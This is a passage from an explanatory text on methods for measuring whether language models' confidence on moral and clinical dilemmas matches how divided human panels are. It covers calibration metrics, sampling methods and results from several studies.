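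Counting hedges and confident words is a crude method because it ignores what each word refers to. "Perhaps she will be frightened, but the doctor should clearly tell her" scores zero because it has one of each, even though the verdict is firm and the hedge is only about her reaction.

### The probability of the answer token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they compute a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can label telling the woman as A and staying silent as B, ask the model for a single letter, and read the probabilities it gives to A and B.

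Suppose the new model gives A a probability of 0.776 and B a probability of 0.024. The remaining 0.2 is spread over other tokens, such as the "It" that would begin "It depends". Researchers usually consider only the permitted answers, so they divide 0.776 by 0.8, the total for A and B, and get 0.97. This is the probability that the model would answer A if it had to pick a letter immediately. It does not measure how experts would vote, and it excludes the 20% chance that the model would have started with another token.

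Researchers often rescale token probabilities before using them as credences on factual questions. They convert the probability to log-odds, divide by a number called the temperature, and convert back. They choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best match accuracy on a separate set of questions. With a temperature of 2, for example, 0.97 becomes 0.85. For a contested moral question, researchers would have to use a temperature chosen on factual questions, and nobody can check whether it still fits.

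Kumaran found that in the models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 and stated confidence between 0.51 and 0.68. The earlier result for ChatGPT differs partly because Tian and colleagues mainly measured how closely confidence matched accuracy. A model can be far too confident overall and still be more confident when it is right.

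Token probabilities lost this advantage with models that reason before answering. Stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Such a model has often written out its conclusion before it answers, so any doubt came earlier in the text, and the probability of the final letter mostly shows that the model is following its own reasoning.

Many companies don't let users see token probabilities. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also use other methods, such as dropout, in which they switch off random parts of the network and check whether the answer changes.

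### Repeated sampling and the form of the question

Repeated sampling, or asking a model the same question several times, measures how consistent its answers are, and anyone who can use the model can do it. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so ten samples will almost certainly give the same answer.

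Even at a normal temperature, ten samples are not many. A model that picks "tell her" 80% of the time will pick it in all ten samples about one time in nine. Repeating the question in the same form also can't show whether the answer depends on that form.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed the statistical method that later studies of this kind build on. It treats a model as a survey respondent and has four steps:

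1. Write the question in several forms. They used three layouts, one with lettered options, one that asks the model to repeat its preferred action, and one that asks whether it prefers the first action to the second. Reversing the order of the actions gives six forms.
2. Sample several replies to each form, and sort them by meaning. "A", "I would tell her" and "The doctor should inform the patient" all count as telling. The probability that a reply means a given action is its *action likelihood*.
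3. Average the action likelihoods over the six forms.
4. Calculate the entropy of that average, which they call the *marginal action entropy*. With two actions, this is the same formula as decision entropy.

A high marginal entropy can have two causes, as two invented models show. Both choose telling the woman two thirds of the time overall.

| Answers for telling | Marginal action entropy (bits) | Average entropy within each form (bits) |
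|---|---|---|
| 100% in four forms, 0% in the other two | 0.92 | 0 |
| 67% in all six forms | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first model always gives the same verdict within a form, but that verdict depends on the form's layout. The second model's verdict varies within every form. Subtracting the average within-form entropy from the marginal entropy gives the part due to layout, which is 0.92 bits for the first model and 0 for the second. The new model's ten identical answers all came from one form, so its verdict could also depend on the layout.

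Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. Most models usually chose the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in the low-ambiguity scenarios, partly because their answers changed with the layout of the question.

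Several of the largest models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had clear preferences even in the high-ambiguity scenarios. Their average entropy there was about 0.7 bits, roughly an 80 to 20 split. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may have caused this.

Comparing the low-ambiguity scenarios with the high-ambiguity ones is an early test of confidence against agreement, with only two levels. But no expert panel voted on the scenarios. Three annotators checked that the low-ambiguity ones had a clearly better action. The researchers wrote the high-ambiguity ones with a model's help and reviewed them themselves. Some models refused to answer a few questions until the researchers told them not to refuse. If a model gave no usable answer to one form of a question, the researchers set its action likelihood for that form to 0.5, so a refusal looked the same as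 an even split.

Since 2023, researchers have begun to use actual votes instead of labels such as "high ambiguity", and models have become able to reason at length before they answer. The form of the question still affects the answers of models that reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models changed about 19% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed.

Their results for ordinary models show why a researcher should vary more than the order of the options. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of dilemmas. But 21% of its verdicts changed when it had to explain itself before giving a verdict, and 39% changed when the same instructions appeared in the system prompt, where developers set a model's general behaviour. Across the four models, retelling the story from another point of view changed 24% of verdicts, while small edits such as a different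 time of day changed 7.5%.

Rewriting a dilemma was more likely to change a model's verdict if the model's repeated answers to it varied. Repeated sampling may therefore help identify close cases, even though getting the same answer ten times out of ten doesn't show that the verdict would hold if the dilemma were rewritten.

### Asking how experts would divide

To get a predicted split, the researcher asks the model how many out of 100 people in a named group would choose each answer. This measures confidence as the daughter understood it. Researchers have begun to check the accuracy of such predictions against real votes.

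The question should describe the experts on the panel, since "experts" might mean physicians to one model and philosophers to another. If panellists could answer "undecided", the question should also let the model predict how many would.

It's best to ask a model to predict how experts split and to state its own confidence in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model that has just predicted a 60 to 40 split may repeat 60% as its own confidence, and the researcher would then have measured the same thing twice.

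### Offering a way out

A researcher can also let the model decline to give a verdict, by adding an answer such as "undecided", and count how often it does so. This count is neither a credence nor a forecast of how experts would vote.

The wording of the answer options also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added two options to a set of moral dilemmas, "equal" for actions that are equally valid and "depends" for cases the model can't decide. In the dying woman's case, "equal" would mean that her claim to the truth and her family's wishes carry equal weight, while "depends" might mean that the doctor should first find out whether she wants to know. A single "undecided" option would combine these two answers.

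Models that are offered a way to express uncertainty don't always use it when they should. Dickerson and colleagues let models flip a coin to choose between two kidney patients, but the models rarely did. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about preferences that the given information could not settle. Models often answered by making an assumption, such as alphabetical order, and an explicit option to express uncertainty prevented this in only some settings.

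*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a model sometimes picks "unknown" because of how the prompt is written rather than because of real doubt. One of its checks is to remove the option and ask the model to choose again. If the new model picks "undecided" every time but then picks "tell her" in all six forms of the question once that option is removed, it has a stable leaning that didn't show in its first answers.

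### Habitual hedging and forced choices

Companies often train chatbots to be cautious and balanced, and a model can learn to hedge on any question that sounds ethical. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave eight models five classic dilemmas. The models often began by saying that such dilemmas have no universally accepted solution or that they had no personal preferences. These disclaimers often delayed a choice but rarely prevented one when the prompt required the model to choose.

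The same training could therefore produce cautious language and firm choices together. To find out whether a model hedges because a case is contested, researchers need to compare its answer with its answers on settled cases. For example, hardly any expert would defend a doctor who hides a diagnosis to sell the patient a useless treatment. If the model says that "thoughtful people disagree" about that doctor too, researchers can't use the phrase to judge how contested the dying woman's case is.

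Forcing a hesitant model to choose makes it look decisive. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly argues that, for people, a forced comparison records a choice made in deep conflict as if it were a firm judgment.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much forcing matters for models. When they gave the models only the dilemma, with no instructions, 21% of replies contained no verdict. With instructions to choose a label, the figure was 2% or less. The verdicts themselves also changed. The models put the blame on the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9% when they could reply freely. These percentages are approximate, because another model sorted the free replies into categories, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only about two thirds of the time.

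The doctor's conversation with a chatbot is more like a free reply than a forced choice. A researcher who tests only forced choices may therefore find the model far more decisive than the doctor does.

### Measures to collect together

No single measure can separate these possibilities, but a small set collected for every question can. Each reply should come from a fresh conversation, at a temperature the researcher reports:

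- **Free reply:** Present the case without asking for a verdict, ten times, and record how often the model recommends an action and which one it is.
- **Forced choice:** Use six forms of the question, ten times each. Calculate the entropy overall and within each form.
- **Choice with a way out:** Add "equal" and "depends on missing facts", and ask ten times.
- **Stated credence:** Ask ten times for the probability that each option is right.
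- **Predicted split:** Ask ten times how the kind of experts on the panel would divide.

This comes to 100 replies per question, or 20,000 for a set of 200 questions. Token probabilities are worth adding if available, along with the total probability of tokens that were not permitted answers. The set should include many settled questions, to identify a model that hedges on everything or gives every answer an 8 out of 10.

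A researcher who can use only two measures should probably choose the stated credence and the predicted split. The stated credence is closest to what a user gets by asking a chatbot how sure it is, and the predicted split is the only measure one can check against a panel's vote without assuming anything about how often experts are right.

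## Scoring the match between confidence and the panel

The simplest way to compare a panel's votes with a model's confidence on the same questions is to treat the majority's answer as correct and use the ordinary calibration scores. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this can make the worse of two models look better.

Suppose a panel of 25 votes on four cases, the third of which is the dying woman's. Two invented models give the majority's answer every time, with these levels of confidence:

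| Panel split | Share in the majority | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 15 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 13 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If the majority is always correct, both models are right in all four cases and should have been 100% confident. Model A's confidence is too low by 0.10 each time. Model B's is too low by 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, an average of 0.275, so A looks much better calibrated.

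Scoring confidence against the panel's splits reverses the result. Model A's confidence differs from the majority's share by 0.06, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.38, an average of 0.21. Model B's differs by 0.06, 0, 0.05 and 0.03, an average of 0.035.

Baan and colleagues imagine an "oracle" model that knows how people voted on every question and reports exactly those shares. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever anyone dissented. The expected calibration error (ECE) counts this gap between accuracy and confidence as a fault, which the oracle could remove only by misreporting the votes.

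They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities with a temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but their average distance from the shares of annotators who chose each label fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and they matched those shares almost exactly on fewer items than before.

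The same reversal occurs between trained models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one version of a model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on the share of annotators who chose each label. The majority-trained version had the better ECE, 0.036 against 0.098. The version trained on shares matched the annotators' shares more closely and was better at identifying the items they disagreed on.

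### Scores that use the whole split

Baan and colleagues propose three replacements. In the formulas below, *f* stands for the model's probabilities for the possible answers, π for the shares of the panel that chose each one, and H for entropy.

The *entropy calibration error* compares how undecided the model is with how divided the panel is:

EntCE = H(*f*) − H(π)

In the dying woman's case, model A's entropy is 0.47 bits and the panel's is 0.97, so the error is −0.50. The minus sign means the model is more decisive than the panel. Researchers usually drop the sign before averaging, because otherwise errors in opposite directions would cancel.

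The *ranking calibration score* (RankCS) is the share of cases in which the model ranks the answers in the same order as the panel. With two answers, it is simply how often the model sides with the majority. With three, it is more demanding. If 15 experts would tell the woman now, seven would first ask what she wants to know and three would stay silent, the model has to rank all three answers in that order.

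The *distribution calibration error* adds up the gaps between the model's probability and the panel's share for each answer, then halves the total:

DistCE = ½ Σ |*f* − π|

For model A on the question about the dying woman, this is ½(|0.90 − 0.60| + |0.10 − 0.40|) = 0.30. When a question has two answers, the result always equals the gap for either answer, so the averages of 0.21 and 0.035 above are the two models' DistCE.

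| Average over the four cases | Model A | Model B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the majority label | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0 |
| EntCE in bits, ignoring the sign | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0 |
| RankCS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DistCE | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0 |

DistCE is the strictest of the three measures. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher probability, so in the dying woman's case, a model that gave 90% to staying silent would have the same EntCE as model A. Its DistCE would be 0.50, compared with 0.30 for model A.

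When panels are small, DistCE can favor a model that overstates agreement. Suppose 80% of all qualified people would give the same answer, and a researcher polls three qualified people at random. Just over half of such panels would be unanimous for that answer, so a model would get its best expected DistCE by reporting 100%. Squaring the gaps makes 80% the best report whatever the panel's size. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared score of this kind.

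Tao and colleagues also use a version of ECE in which one randomly drawn annotator marks each answer right or wrong. They repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. In a small artificial dataset, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items, and the rest were clear-cut. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit the majority labels improved its ordinary ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but worsened the random-annotator version from 6.26% to 9.64%. Nearly all the remaining error came from the items that divided annotators.

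The random-annotator version roughly measures what the daughter wants to know, how often an expert would agree with the model. But a model can do well on it without distinguishing between cases. Across the four cases, a randomly chosen panellist agrees with the majority 72% of the time. A model that always gave the majority's answer with 72% confidence would therefore have an expected error close to zero over many such cases, but its DistCE would be 0.16.

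### Whether confidence falls as disagreement grows

Many studies report a rank correlation instead. The researcher ranks the cases by the size of the panel's majority, ranks them again by the model's confidence, and compares the two orders. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of cases and *d* is the difference between a case's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Model B ranks the four cases exactly as the panel does, so its correlation is 1. If it had swapped its figures for the second and third cases, two cases would each be one rank out, and the correlation would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

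Model A's rank correlation is undefined because its confidence never varies, which makes the calculation zero divided by zero. A study that leaves such models out of its average will make models in general look more responsive than they are. Nearly constant confidence also causes trouble. If model A gave 89% in the last case and 90% in the others, that single percentage point would give it a correlation of 0.77.

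A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that a model's confidence is reasonable. A third model that gave 99%, 97%, 95% and 93% would have a rank correlation of 1, but its DistCE would be 0.24, worse than model A's. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found something similar in image recognition. The models' uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 with annotators' disagreement, yet on half of the images in one dataset, all eight models gave the same label while the annotators disagreed. That figure makes the models look worse than they are, since one dissenter among about 50 annotators counted as disagreement.

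Correlation and distance can rank models differently. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give an example in which 33% of annotators choose a label for one item and 40% choose it for another. Predictions of 40% and 33% are each only 7 points off, but they put the items in the wrong order. Predictions of 15% and 40% get the order right but miss the first item by 18 points. Ni and colleagues therefore report both measures.

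A high correlation can come mostly from a model being more confident on settled questions than on contested ones. Suppose a model gives 95% on the 50 most settled of 100 questions and 85% on the 50 most contested. The rank correlation between its confidence and the panel's agreement is about 0.87, even though it gives the same confidence for a 20 to 5 vote as for a 13 to 12 vote if both fall in the contested half. Recalculating the correlation within the contested half would reveal this.

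### How panel noise caps the score

The votes of 25 people show only roughly how all qualified people would divide, so even a model whose confidence equaled the true shares would not match the panel perfectly. Its expected correlation with the panel's shares depends on the size of the panel and on how much the questions differ. The table gives this correlation, first if true majorities are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and then if every question is contested.

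| Experts per question | True majorities from 50% to 100% | True majorities from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be mediocre on a broad set of questions with 25 experts each, but close to the maximum achievable on a set of contested questions.

Researchers don't know the true shares, but they can estimate the cap by splitting the panel in half:

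1. Divide the panel at random into two halves, and work out the level of agreement on each question within each half.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two halves across all the questions. Repeat this with many random divisions and take the average, *r*.
3. Half a panel is noisier than a whole one, so correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r* / (1 + *r*). The result is the panel's reliability.
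4. Take the square root of the reliability. This is the cap.

If the halves correlate at 0.61, the reliability is 1.22 / 1.61, or 0.76, and the cap is 0.87. The method works best for ordinary correlations with average ratings or vote shares, and it gives only an approximate cap for rank correlations or entropies.

Noise in the model's confidence scores lowers the cap further. If the researcher measures confidence by asking the model ten times, another ten replies would give a slightly different result. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares people's ratings of images with those of neural networks, sets the cap at the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. With 0.76 for the panel and 0.80 for the model, the cap is 0.78. The model's reliability comes from splitting its replies in half, as with the panel, and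 *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this with repeated trials.

Because a panel is only a sample of experts, even a model that reported the true shares exactly would have an expected distance score above zero. If the true shares in the four cases were 0.96, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.52, that model's average DistCE against a new panel of 25 would be about 0.06. Model B's 0.035 is lower. This could easily be luck over four cases, but over several hundred it would suggest that the model had access to the votes.

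Baan and colleagues estimated a realistic target from the votes. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated the resulting shares as a model's predictions, and did the same with another 20. The two sets of predictions had almost the same spread of errors. RoBERTa's errors were much larger, and their spread overlapped by only about half with that of the 20-vote predictions, so noise in the votes can't explain its poor score.

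Ranking questions by disagreement seems to require more raters than estimating the share who choose each answer. When Kohli trained models on votes from fewer annotators, the models' match with the shares from the full set of annotators had nearly stopped improving at about ten annotators per item. The models' ability to tell which items divided people kept improving until there were 20 to 50 annotators per item. These numbers come from one language task with three possible answers, so they may not apply to moral cases.

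### A model may be right to be surer than the panel

A low DistCE shows that a model's confidence is a good forecast of the panel's votes, but not that it is a good credence. If 25 experts split 15 to 10, a confidence of 0.60 matches the vote, yet the same vote can support a credence of 0.88 if each expert is independent and right 60% of the time.

On that assumption, the four votes support credences of more than 0.999, 0.998, 0.88 and 0.60. Model A is off by 0.13 on average and model B by 0.15, so A is slightly better. If the experts are right only 55% of the time, A is off by 0.17 and B by 0.08. Which model has better credences therefore depends on how reliable the experts are, which none of these scores can measure.

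Where the correct answers are known, the majority's share of the vote is often too low as a measure of confidence in its answer. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was generally true across 39 datasets that people had labelled for tasks such as image annotation and toxic comment detection. The jury theorem helps explain this, because the majority of a large group can be right far more often than any one member.

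Methods that calculate a credence from the votes, such as Dawid–Skene, erred in the other direction. They were overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for the plain vote share. A model can therefore be right to be more confident than a divided panel, but it can easily be overconfident. The theory behind these results assumes that annotators' errors are independent, which is doubtful for experts who trained together.

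Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that one set of probabilities shouldn't have to express both a model's uncertainty about its answer and the variation among people. If a model assigns equal probability to two answers, a reader can't tell whether people are evenly divided or the model is uncertain. Asking separately for a credence and a predicted split among people avoids this problem.

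### Reading a published result

Four questions help in judging a study that reports how well models' confidence matches human agreement:

- **Which measure of confidence did it use?** A result for repeated sampling may not hold for stated confidence or predicted splits. It also helps to know how much the measure varied, since a correlation means little if most of the values are the same.
- **Whose agreement did it measure?** Physicians, philosophers and Reddit users may divide differently on the same case.
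- **How many people judged each question?** Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, note that most language datasets have only three to five annotations per item. Without an estimate of the noise cap, a low correlation could be the panel's fault.
- **Do easy cases drive the result?** Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with Reddit users on 1,618 dilemmas. The average gap for the best GPT models was 0.25, but it rose to about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided users most.

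Chandak and colleagues gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 American physicians and asked 12 models about each dilemma ten times. The rank correlations between the entropy of the models' answers and the entropy of the physicians' answers averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. With 50 dilemmas, correlations between unrelated rankings would usually fall within about 0.28 of zero, so these results are roughly what chance would produce.

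The study measured confidence by repeated sampling, and 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, so at least half of each of those models' cases were tied at zero. More than 70% of the physicians chose the same option in 26 of the 50 dilemmas, so the set included some fairly easy cases, but the average correlation between the models' consistency and the physicians' agreement was still close to zero. Noise in the panel is unlikely to explain this, because the physicians' agreement varied widely from case to case. The result is good evidence that asking these models the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal which cases divide physicians. It leaves open whether the models' stated confidence or predicted splits would.

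## What the tests have found

The test closest to the dying woman's case is ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues gave to 25 physicians and 12 models. When the researchers repeated a question, the models nearly always gave the same answer, whether or not the case had divided the physicians. Confidence tracks disagreement better when researchers ask models how sure they are. In the closest test of that kind, models reported lower confidence on questions that divided the public, although the link was only moderate.

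### Fifty dilemmas and 25 physicians

In one ValuePrism case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, but perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several staff think the procedures have become disproportionate. The respondent must choose between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube that day to keep her comfortable.

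Every case sets at least two of four values against each other: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to others). Neither option can be better on every value. Each case also includes what the patient or family wants and why the decision can't wait, and leaves no obvious third option. The dying woman's case would not qualify, because it leaves out what she wants and the doctor could ask her. These rules remove much of the disagreement over missing facts, so a split among physicians should mostly reflect differences in their values.

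OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from ones in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. GPT-5.2 was also one of the 12 models in the test, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

The panel was a convenience sample of physicians working in the United States, recruited mainly through academic medical centres. Each worked unpaid for about an hour and could not see the others' answers. The median entropy of their decisions across cases was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18 to 7 vote. The vote was 16 to 9 or closer in a quarter of the cases, and 22 to 3 or more lopsided in another quarter.

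Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero over their ten answers. If a model's answers had varied as much as the physicians' did, it would have given ten identical answers only about 4% of the time on a case that split the physicians 18 to 7.

A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases and was less consistent on the other nine or so. Those were not especially the cases on which physicians disagreed, so the correlation between the entropy of the models' answers and that of the physicians' answers averaged −0.005.

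Ten answers per case give only a coarse measure of a model's confidence. If a model picked its preferred option 99% of the time on settled cases and 95% on contested ones, all ten answers would match on about 90% of the settled cases but only 60% of the contested ones. That gap would probably show up in an average over 12 models. If the figures were 99.9% and 99%, the study could easily miss the difference, though a difference that small would be useless to a doctor who asks once.

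The models stayed consistent when Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose one option. Across the ten models tested this way, about 99% of replies still recommended an option, and every model's median entropy was zero. The exact wording of the cases also had little effect. Rephrasing the morally important sentences changed fewer than 9% of answers from three leading models, compared with 3% when the researchers asked the same question again. Reversing one of the moral considerations, for example by saying that a patient preferred treatment B to treatment A, changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to the content, but they usually recommended the same option even after the reversal.

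In July 2026, the researchers repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 46 of the 50 cases, up from 40 for GPT-5.2. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six cases (12%), so a clinic that switched between the models would have received the opposite advice on those cases. Asking either model the same question repeatedly would have done little to reveal this.

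All of this concerns repeated sampling. Nobody asked the models in this test how sure they were, or how they expected physicians to vote.

### Both sides in the explanation, one in the verdict

The models' written replies were more balanced than their choices. Chandak and colleagues used another language model to label which of the four values each sentence discussed. They calculated what share of the values favouring each option the reply mentioned, and averaged the two shares. The average over all models was 0.86 out of 1. A similar score for how much of the reply discussed those values was lower, at 0.61, which may mean that models wrote more about the side they had chosen.

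The dying woman's doctor will probably learn from such a reply about her claim to be told the truth and her children's fears, but he won't learn that ten of 25 experts would follow the children's wishes. A reply can mention the losing side's reasons on every question, even when nearly all physicians agree, so mentioning them is poor evidence that experts are split.

The choices also showed which values each model put first. Autonomy had an estimated weight of 44% in the physicians' combined votes, compared with 6% for GPT-5.2 and between 7% and 13% for Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. Those four models were further from the physicians' combined profile than about 95% of individual physicians were, while the other eight were not. These weights depend on how reviewers labelled the cases. With labels from a separate round of physician review, the top value changed for six of the 12 models, although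 GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians.

The models' value profiles differed from each other about as much as the physicians' did. A group of models might therefore reproduce more of the physicians' disagreement than one model asked ten times, but the study did not test this.

### Stated confidence and 727 Americans

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked models how sure they were. They also had a sample of 727 people that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity rate the morality of 144 short scenarios on a scale from −4 to +4. Half of the scenarios came from earlier studies, and the other half were new versions that changed something morally important, such as whether the person meant to cause harm.

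Three OpenAI models rated the same scenarios and gave their confidence in each rating from 1 to 7. They also estimated how much people's ratings would vary, both on a scale from 1 to 7 and as a standard deviation. The researchers compared all these figures with the actual standard deviation of people's ratings.

| Correlation across the 144 scenarios | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
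| Stated confidence and people's disagreement | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Predicted variation (1 to 7) and people's disagreement | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Predicted standard deviation and people's disagreement | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence and distance from people's average rating | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

All three models were less confident where people disagreed more, and the newest model's confidence tracked disagreement best. When GPT-5's confidence was one point lower, the standard deviation of people's ratings was about 0.22 points higher on average. The typical standard deviation was about 1.35, so even a three-point drop in confidence would correspond to an increase of only about 50%.

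One reason to be careful with the −0.44 is that the models gave their confidence in the same reply as their estimates of how much people would vary, so they may have partly based one on the other. A model asked only to rate a scenario and give its confidence might do worse.

Standard deviation can also be high when all the participants think an act is wrong. If half of them rate it −4 and half rate it −1, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is above average for this study. The panel's 15 to 10 vote is a split over what is right, because the two sides would have the doctor do opposite things.

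Unclear wording could also explain part of the result. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios that people found confusing (a correlation of −0.35). People's ratings also varied more on confusing scenarios, with a correlation of 0.38 in a slightly larger set of 204 scenarios. If that figure is similar for the 144 scenarios, most of the link between GPT-5's confidence and people's disagreement would remain after removing the effect of confusion, with a correlation of about −0.35.

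GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation gave a somewhat stronger correlation than its confidence did (0.53 versus 0.44), but with 144 scenarios the difference could be chance. GPT-3.5's estimates of how much people would vary gave a correlation twice as strong as its confidence did.

### Confidence and the model's own errors

GPT-5's ratings followed people's average ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.97, but were typically off by about one point on the nine-point scale. Its confidence did not predict when its ratings would be further off. GPT-4o mini's ratings tended to be further from the average when it was more confident.

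GPT-5's moral ratings were no closer to the average person's view when it was surer of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like the dying woman's daughter, reads a model's confidence as a sign of how close its rating is to that view. But the figures were for the models' confidence in their own moral ratings, and confidence about what is right need not depend on how close a model is to public opinion.

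The result also fits Kumaran's finding that, on factual questions, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right.

The models also estimated what share of people would choose each point on the scale, and GPT-5's confidence was more useful for predicting how accurate those estimates were. When GPT-5 was more confident in its own rating, its estimated shares were closer to the real ones. The correlation between its confidence and the total distance between estimated and real shares was −0.39. For GPT-3.5, higher confidence went with worse estimates, and for GPT-4o mini there was no link. Perhaps only stronger models show GPT-5's pattern, but a single model is thin evidence for that.

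Dillion and colleagues also asked four models, including these three, to rate each scenario 500 times, and used the answers to predict how people would respond. This method was consistently among the worst of the five they compared. Asking a model directly for the share of people who would give each rating, or for an average and a standard deviation, generally came closer to the real ratings, though the best method varied by model. A model can therefore give almost the same answer every time and still be able to describe, when asked, how people differ.

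### Family values in 32 countries

Dillion and colleagues ran a second test using an international survey on family and gender roles, which aimed to reach 1,400 people in each of 32 countries. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B estimated the average answer to 36 questions and gave their confidence in each estimate. The models were explicitly predicting other people's views, so a large gap between an estimate and the survey average was a mistake.

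If a model's confidence is useful, it should be lower where people disagree more and where the model's estimate is further off, so all of that model's correlations in the table below would be negative.

| Correlation with stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, each question in each country | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| Disagreement, each question over all countries | 0.03 | −0.48 |
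| Error, each question in each country | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Error, each question over all countries | 0.35 | −0.39 |

Llama's confidence was moderately informative in every row. GPT-4.1's confidence was close to useless for individual questions. Over all countries, GPT-4.1 was more confident when its estimates were worse, although that result comes from only 36 questions.

GPT-4.1 did better at distinguishing countries. In countries where its average confidence was higher, its estimates tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.42 with error) and people tended to disagree less (−0.45). Its confidence may have reflected how well it could estimate a country's views more than how contested a question was. Its estimates were among the most accurate for the United States and among the least accurate for Japan. If the dying woman's family comes from a country where the model's estimates are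 less accurate, its forecast of what people there would want deserves less trust, and GPT-4.1's confidence might give some warning of that.

Results for one model also don't carry over to another. A researcher would have concluded that confidence tracks disagreement across cultures after testing only Llama, but might have concluded that it hardly does after testing only GPT-4.1.

### A gap that grows by arithmetic

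Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they asked each model for as many verdicts as there were comments, then compared the share of verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of commenters who did. The two shares were close when nearly all commenters agreed, and the gap widened as commenters became more divided.

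Any model with a fixed verdict would show this same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that models fail on contested questions in particular. If a model always says an act is acceptable, the gap is 5 points when 95% of people agree and 50 points when 50% do. The table shows the gap for three invented models, each of which gives the majority's answer at the same rate on every dilemma.

| Share of people in the majority | Model gives majority's answer 100% of the time | 84% of the time | 50% of the time |
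|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 |

On the most divided dilemmas, the average gap for the GPT models was about 0.34. A model that gave one answer about 84% of the time would produce that gap on an evenly split question, even if it behaved the same way on settled ones. The growing gap shows that the models were much more decisive than the commenters as a group. Testing whether the models were any less decisive on contested dilemmas would require checking whether their own answers varied more there.

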